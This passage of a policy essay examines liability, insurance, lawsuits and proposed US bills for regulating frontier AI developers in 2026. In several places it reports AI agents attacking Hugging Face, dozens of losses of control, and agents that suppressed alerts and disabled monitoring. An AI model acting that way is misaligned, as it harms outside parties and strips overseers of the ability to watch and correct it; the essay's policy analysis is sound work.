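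A limit like this makes compensation quicker and more certain, but it does not limit the harm itself, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. An American operator would not be liable for most of a loss that size, so the Act leaves much of the judgment-proof problem in place. Kierans and colleagues still see some use for a cap as an incentive for companies to accept rigorous safety standards. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the plant's security was inadequate. The same rule for AI would give developers a stronger reason to protect their models from theft.

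After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) credits it with spreading professional safety norms before regulators had written them into rules. The operators' mutual insurer requires membership and can charge a plant more if the institute rates it poorly. American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much the premiums contributed, because the federal regulator, which can close a plant, also became stricter, and a reliable plant sells more electricity.

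CSIS warns against copying the nuclear scheme too closely. America has about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one regulator, whereas one fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. This difference is a serious problem for insuring everyone who uses AI, but it matters less for an accident that begins inside a developer, since there are even fewer leading developers than nuclear operators.

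### What insurers cover in late 2026

Many ordinary business policies still cover AI losses because insurers wrote them before AI was common and did not exclude it. A July report from AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose premiums did not account for the risk.

Insurers are now trying to remove AI from their coverage. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One clause, proposed by W.R. Berkley, would exclude any "actual or alleged use" of AI. These approvals overstate how much coverage insurers have withdrawn so far. AIG, for instance, has permission for an exclusion but says it does not currently plan to use it. Exclusions may also be hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved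 in a cyberattack, according to EconoFact.

A few insurers sell special AI policies, mainly to companies that use AI. Munich Re pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers false or poor output up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Some insurers ask about safeguards first. Beazley requires clients to answer structured questions about AI governance before it will cover them.

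Frontier developers can buy more cover, but far less than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that sources disagreed about the figure. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement alone was five times as large, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay all of it.

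No insurer appears to offer a frontier developer meaningful cover for a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). An insurer with $300 million at stake in the 1-in-1,000 catastrophe above would expect to lose $300,000 a year, which may be less than the pay of one engineer qualified to inspect the developer.

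The insurance broker Aon says insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers normally rely on only a few clients having a bad year at the same time. Insurers also know little about the models. Developers restrict access to some of the most capable ones, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers can only "price uncertainty rather than risk".

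Developers have also reduced their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model could recover only $1 million. The main exception is that OpenAI and several rivals protect customers against some intellectual property claims.

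These limits do not bind outsiders. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents attacked it. It has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider AI community, according to CSIS, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study.

### The November 2026 lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco within four days try to change developers' conduct. On 12 November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The non-profits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties seek court orders and the return of lost money, but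 not damages.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also interprets Anthropic's amended prospectus to mean that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they do not prove that developing AI is unlawful. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry without a decision from the legislature.

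California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, has a narrower target. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. On 29 September, before any lawsuit, the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Private litigants lack this power. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case proceeds, a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

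*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the $2,500 penalty for each violation would apply separately to each defendant found responsible. The total would depend mostly on how the court counted violations. If each of the 80 known losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

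Neither lawsuit gives insurers much reason to police developers. The non-profits want a court order, which costs an insurer little beyond legal fees. In unfair competition cases that the attorney general brings, California law forbids insurers from paying the penalties, so OpenAI would have to pay them itself. That avoids moral hazard but leaves insurers with little money at stake. They would have more at stake if injured people and businesses claimed damages.

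Lawsuits can also push developers to move faster. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. A law that makes it easier to sue developers in general could also strengthen plaintiffs like these.

### How legal rules change the balance

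Suppose an accident costs a business $100 million. To recover the money, the business must show that it has the right to sue, that the developer's model caused the loss, and that the developer was at fault. If its chances of succeeding at each step are 50%, 50% and 40%, it has a 10% chance of winning, and the developer's expected payment is $10 million.

| Legal rule | Chance of winning | Developer's expected payment |
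|---|---|---|
| The victim must prove all three | 10% | $10 million |
| The victim need not prove fault | 25% | $25 million |
| The developer must also disprove causation, which raises the victim's chance on that point to 80% | 40% | $40 million |

The figures are invented, but they show that a legislature can quadruple a developer's expected payment without changing the amount of damages. If the developer is insured, the insurer then has four times as much reason to inspect the developer.

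Standing, the right to bring a case, matters most when harm is widespread or has not happened yet. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without such a loss. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was not just preparation for a lawsuit. If the non-profits also succeed, campaign groups could put pressure on developers more regularly. Their standing would still depend on what they had spent, not on how dangerous a model was.

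The burden of proof matters because developers hold most of the evidence. Someone harmed by a cyberattack may never learn which model carried it out. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But the rules compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

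Under negligence, the usual fault rule, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else did. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major AI lab has the same problem, would not be a complete defence in a negligence case.

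Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Victims do not have to show what a reasonable AI developer would have done, which is difficult when experts disagree about good practice. The developer also has a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require. But strict liability can discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones, since developers pay for the harm but do not receive all of the benefits. Neither strict liability nor negligence can make a company pay more than it has.

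Florida pleaded both negligence and strict liability in its June lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Office of the Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could influence a chief executive who would not be personally affected by a fine on the company. It would have less influence if the company or its insurer paid on his behalf.

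Stronger liability can discourage openness. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less, which would leave insurers, regulators and the public knowing less about the risks. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on an aviation scheme, under which regulators generally do not penalise people for honest mistakes they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could protect the report and still let victims sue over the harm.

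## How the approach fails and where direct regulation does better

Safety boards, audits and liability can all push a developer towards caution, but they have to be strong enough to counter the pressure for speed. Dunsire thought a government could steer a conflict by strengthening one side only if the conflict stays within bounds by itself, the people involved act on their interests, the sides are roughly equal, and officials know enough to predict how each side will respond. People who want more caution in AI do act, as the lawsuits and resignations of 2026 show, but the other three conditions are harder to meet.

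### A race that feeds itself

A company that is moving too fast can correct itself through internal debate. In the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring that it said the attack had made more urgent. But it took an accident to prompt much of this caution. Relying on accidents in this way is tolerable while they do little damage, but it fails if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

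Nothing similar holds back the race between companies. Each release by one company makes waiting more expensive for the others, which is how Dunsire described an arms race. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its business by delaying a release, it would give up about $1.7 billion a quarter at its recent revenue, and those customers would go to a rival that had not waited. A government that strengthened the safety staff of only one developer would therefore move some business to less careful developers.

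Putting every developer under the same law removes much of this problem, and some developers say they want to slow down together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that the company would help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. But an American law would still leave foreign rivals free to continue, so officials who worry about China will probably resist any measure that would slow American companies significantly.

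### Unequal sides and too little information

Strengthening the cautious side helps less when the commercial side has much more at stake. In the contest model described earlier, the commercial side had four times as much at stake, and doubling the weight of the cautious side's arguments raised the cautious side's chance of winning from 20% to 33%. If the commercial side had fifty times as much at stake, the same help would raise that chance from 2% to just under 4%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but Anthropic's spending commitments suggest it is high, and safety staff who own shares in their company also lose money when a launch slips.

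Disputes over a safety precaution are closer when the precaution requires little sacrifice. Running a monitor on every security test uses computing power but seldom prevents a launch, so a safety team with slightly more influence could win that argument. The same small gain in influence is unlikely to stop the release of a company's best model.

Officials also find it hard to predict what a shift will do. California, for instance, probably did not expect Anthropic and OpenAI to respond to SB 53 with separate, thinner frameworks. Dunsire's advice to make a small change, wait and adjust is hard to follow when developers release major models every few months, because the contest may have changed before officials can see the effect of their last adjustment.

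### How developers push back

Developers also try to change the rules under which these actors compete. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports lobbying of $6.5 million by Meta and $3.35 million by Google in one set of disclosures. Both companies also lobby on many other issues, so these totals overstate their spending on AI lobbying.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. At that stage, the side favouring lighter rules had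 about five times as much money. Public First Action also relies on a developer for funding, so it could lose a large donor if Anthropic's interests changed.

In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Encode's general counsel said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding its opponents and that Encode had intervened on Musk's side. Courts allow this kind of inquiry, and Musk is both a rival and a litigant. But a subpoena can weaken a small group whatever its purpose, because the group has to pay lawyers to answer it.

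The longest campaign has been to override state laws. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) makes the usual argument that conflicting state rules raise costs, discourage investment, and make it harder for American companies to compete with China. It particularly objects to one state regulating frontier models used nationwide. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Representative Jay Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to support an override. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model.

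The case for a single national rule is reasonable if the rule is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. ARI (2026) also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set the safety standards.

Developers have asked for federal legislation as well. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices in September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic drafted a bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would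 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic described these as sensible policies it had promoted since June. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. That is a little unfair, since California's legislators had already used almost the same figures in SB 53. A better objection is that SB 53 uses the figures to decide which dangers a company must report. Anthropic would use them to limit when the government may act, and the Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below that threshold.

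The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. As in Gujarat, an evaluator could still fear losing the next contract.

### When a government leans the other way

A government can use the same tools to weaken caution. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states whose laws they found too burdensome. Both measures are biasing in Dunsire's sense, and they favor faster AI development.

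The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use its power as a customer. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but the company kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human involvement.

The Pentagon argued that the law and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. It added that it did not want to use AI for either of the purposes Anthropic had ruled out. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

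On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

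The Pentagon needed to know that its software would work when needed, and Anthropic was entitled to refuse to sell its product for uses it considered unsafe. The Pentagon could have settled the contract dispute by buying from another company. Instead it blacklisted Anthropic, which could drive away Anthropic's other customers and discourage other developers from setting their own limits. The blacklisting did not ruin Anthropic, but a smaller company might have given in.

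### Release decisions without published rules

In early December 2026, no federal statute required developers to get permission before releasing a model. The government reviews that Trump ordered in June and the September accord were both formally voluntary.

In practice, officials seem to have more control than this suggests. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants a statute, so it has a reason to make the present system look arbitrary. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release.

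These delays may well have prevented harm, but outsiders can't check decisions that officials make informally. A company can't show that it passed a test nobody published, and it has no written decision to challenge in court. The public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company, and the Pentagon dispute makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Private pressure on a developer also avoids the usual checks on laws and public spending, and Dunsire had relied on those checks to defend collibration.

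### Who could block a model under the three bills

Three bills before Congress would give such decisions a legal basis. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | SAFE AI Act (November outline) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff |
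| How the government could stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order | Emergency authority | It withholds approval before release |
| What would justify it | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "serious and immediate danger" | The developer needs a licence, so the government need not prove an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of how an emergency power would work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in Anthropic's draft.

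The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal, longer than the average gap between major releases. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A developer that violates an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, about 5% of what Anthropic earned on an average day in its third quarter. Wilful violations are also crimes, which would probably frighten managers more than the fines.

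The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it sounds. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be imminent, but perhaps the disaster itself does not. A model that can already help make a biological weapon might qualify before anyone tries to use it that way, though a court would have to decide.

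The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who now hold back releases informally for that reason would have to write down their evidence and defend it. They could still pressure a company for other reasons, as the Pentagon did.

Another part of the bill sets a weaker test for everyday safety. Licensed private verifiers would check whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass with a 2% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, since the expected loss is only $100 billion. Most of the benefits might go to the developer and its customers, but the catastrophe could harm anyone.

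*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives less detail about the SAFE AI Act. The bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an outside check on developers' work. Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, a Republican, wanted companies to show they had done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use.

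The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring a licence. Officials must be satisfied before a licensed model can proceed, whereas under an emergency power a model proceeds unless they find a danger in time. Licensing therefore suits a regulator that expects to learn of dangers late. But a licence needed only for release would not cover internal use, which the July FRONTIER Act covers.

The July version would have overridden the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Within a few months, the developers' longest campaign had lost ground, at least on paper. By December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

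### The case against direct regulation

The government may not know how to judge a model. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. An agency required to license models tomorrow would therefore have to approve or refuse them on poor evidence. ARI accepts that the private market for verifiers is not ready, and proposes that the government do the testing, with special hiring and pay powers to help it compete for staff.

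Direct rules also take a long time to pass. Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would also have let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks became public in Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and had stalled two and a half weeks later (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

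Regulation would take time to have an effect even after a law passed. The July FRONTIER Act would give the new regulator 180 days to write minimum standards, and developers at least a year to publish frameworks that meet them. A developer could release three major models in that time.

Fixed definitions go out of date too. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July bill lets the regulator raise this threshold but not lower it. ARI points out that more efficient training may let a smaller model match today's best, so a dangerous model could eventually fall outside the law.

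Regulation can protect established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. The July bill limits this by applying its audits only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and compulsory verifiers only to those that have spent $10 billion, so it would have little effect on start-ups. But the handful of companies above those thresholds would have the lawyers and staff to shape how the agency interprets its rules, and a new rival would have to meet standards written around their methods.

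The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the power. An official who wants to punish a developer could delay its licence and never give a reason. An emergency order is harder to abuse because the official has to act openly and then defend the decision to a judge. ARI would limit the power further by making an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Officials would then have to go to court, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves a blocked company to seek a hearing. Three days is short for such technical evidence, but the order would stay in force for a limited period while the court decides.

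### Which decisions suit which method

Indirect measures suit decisions that depend on knowledge inside the company and that managers can correct later. Safety staff know better than officials which tests are too easy, where monitoring has gaps and which near misses deserve attention. A government can give them computing power, protection from dismissal and someone outside the company to talk to, and leave the details to them. It can adjust these measures later if it gets the balance slightly wrong.

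Direct rules suit decisions where a single mistake could do enormous harm, mostly to people outside the company. The clearest example is the decision to release or internally use a model that could help make a biological weapon. Direct rules also suit limits on how fast companies advance, since no developer can keep to such a limit alone without losing ground to the others. Some minimum duties are also simple enough for an agency to enforce now, such as reporting every escape from a test or running a monitor whenever an agent could reach the internet.

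The two methods can be combined in a single decision. Suppose a safety team objects that a new model might help attack power stations. The law could delay the release for ten working days while government evaluators examine only that question. The launch would then go ahead unless they found a good reason to extend the delay. The safety team would supply the knowledge and the state would make the final decision, as with the Swedish safety delegates. Evaluators would have to be ready before the first objection arrived, and the law would need a way to deal with teams that object to everything or never object.

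Most indirect measures probably need a direct sanction behind them. Better audits cut pollution in Gujarat, where the state pollution board could punish factories, while England's speak-up guardians cannot make an NHS trust act on the warnings they pass on. The threat of a sanction also has to be credible, and a temporary stop on one model is a more credible threat than shutting a developer down.

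A power to block models also depends on people who will report the dangerous ones. Suppose officials learn of 20% of dangerous models in time and stop 90% of those, preventing 18% of dangerous releases. If better protection for staff raised the share officials learn about to 50%, they would prevent 45% without any new power. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the July FRONTIER Act left out something important. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, although it created a confidential channel for reporting incidents. An engineer could use the channel to warn the regulator about a dangerous model, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.
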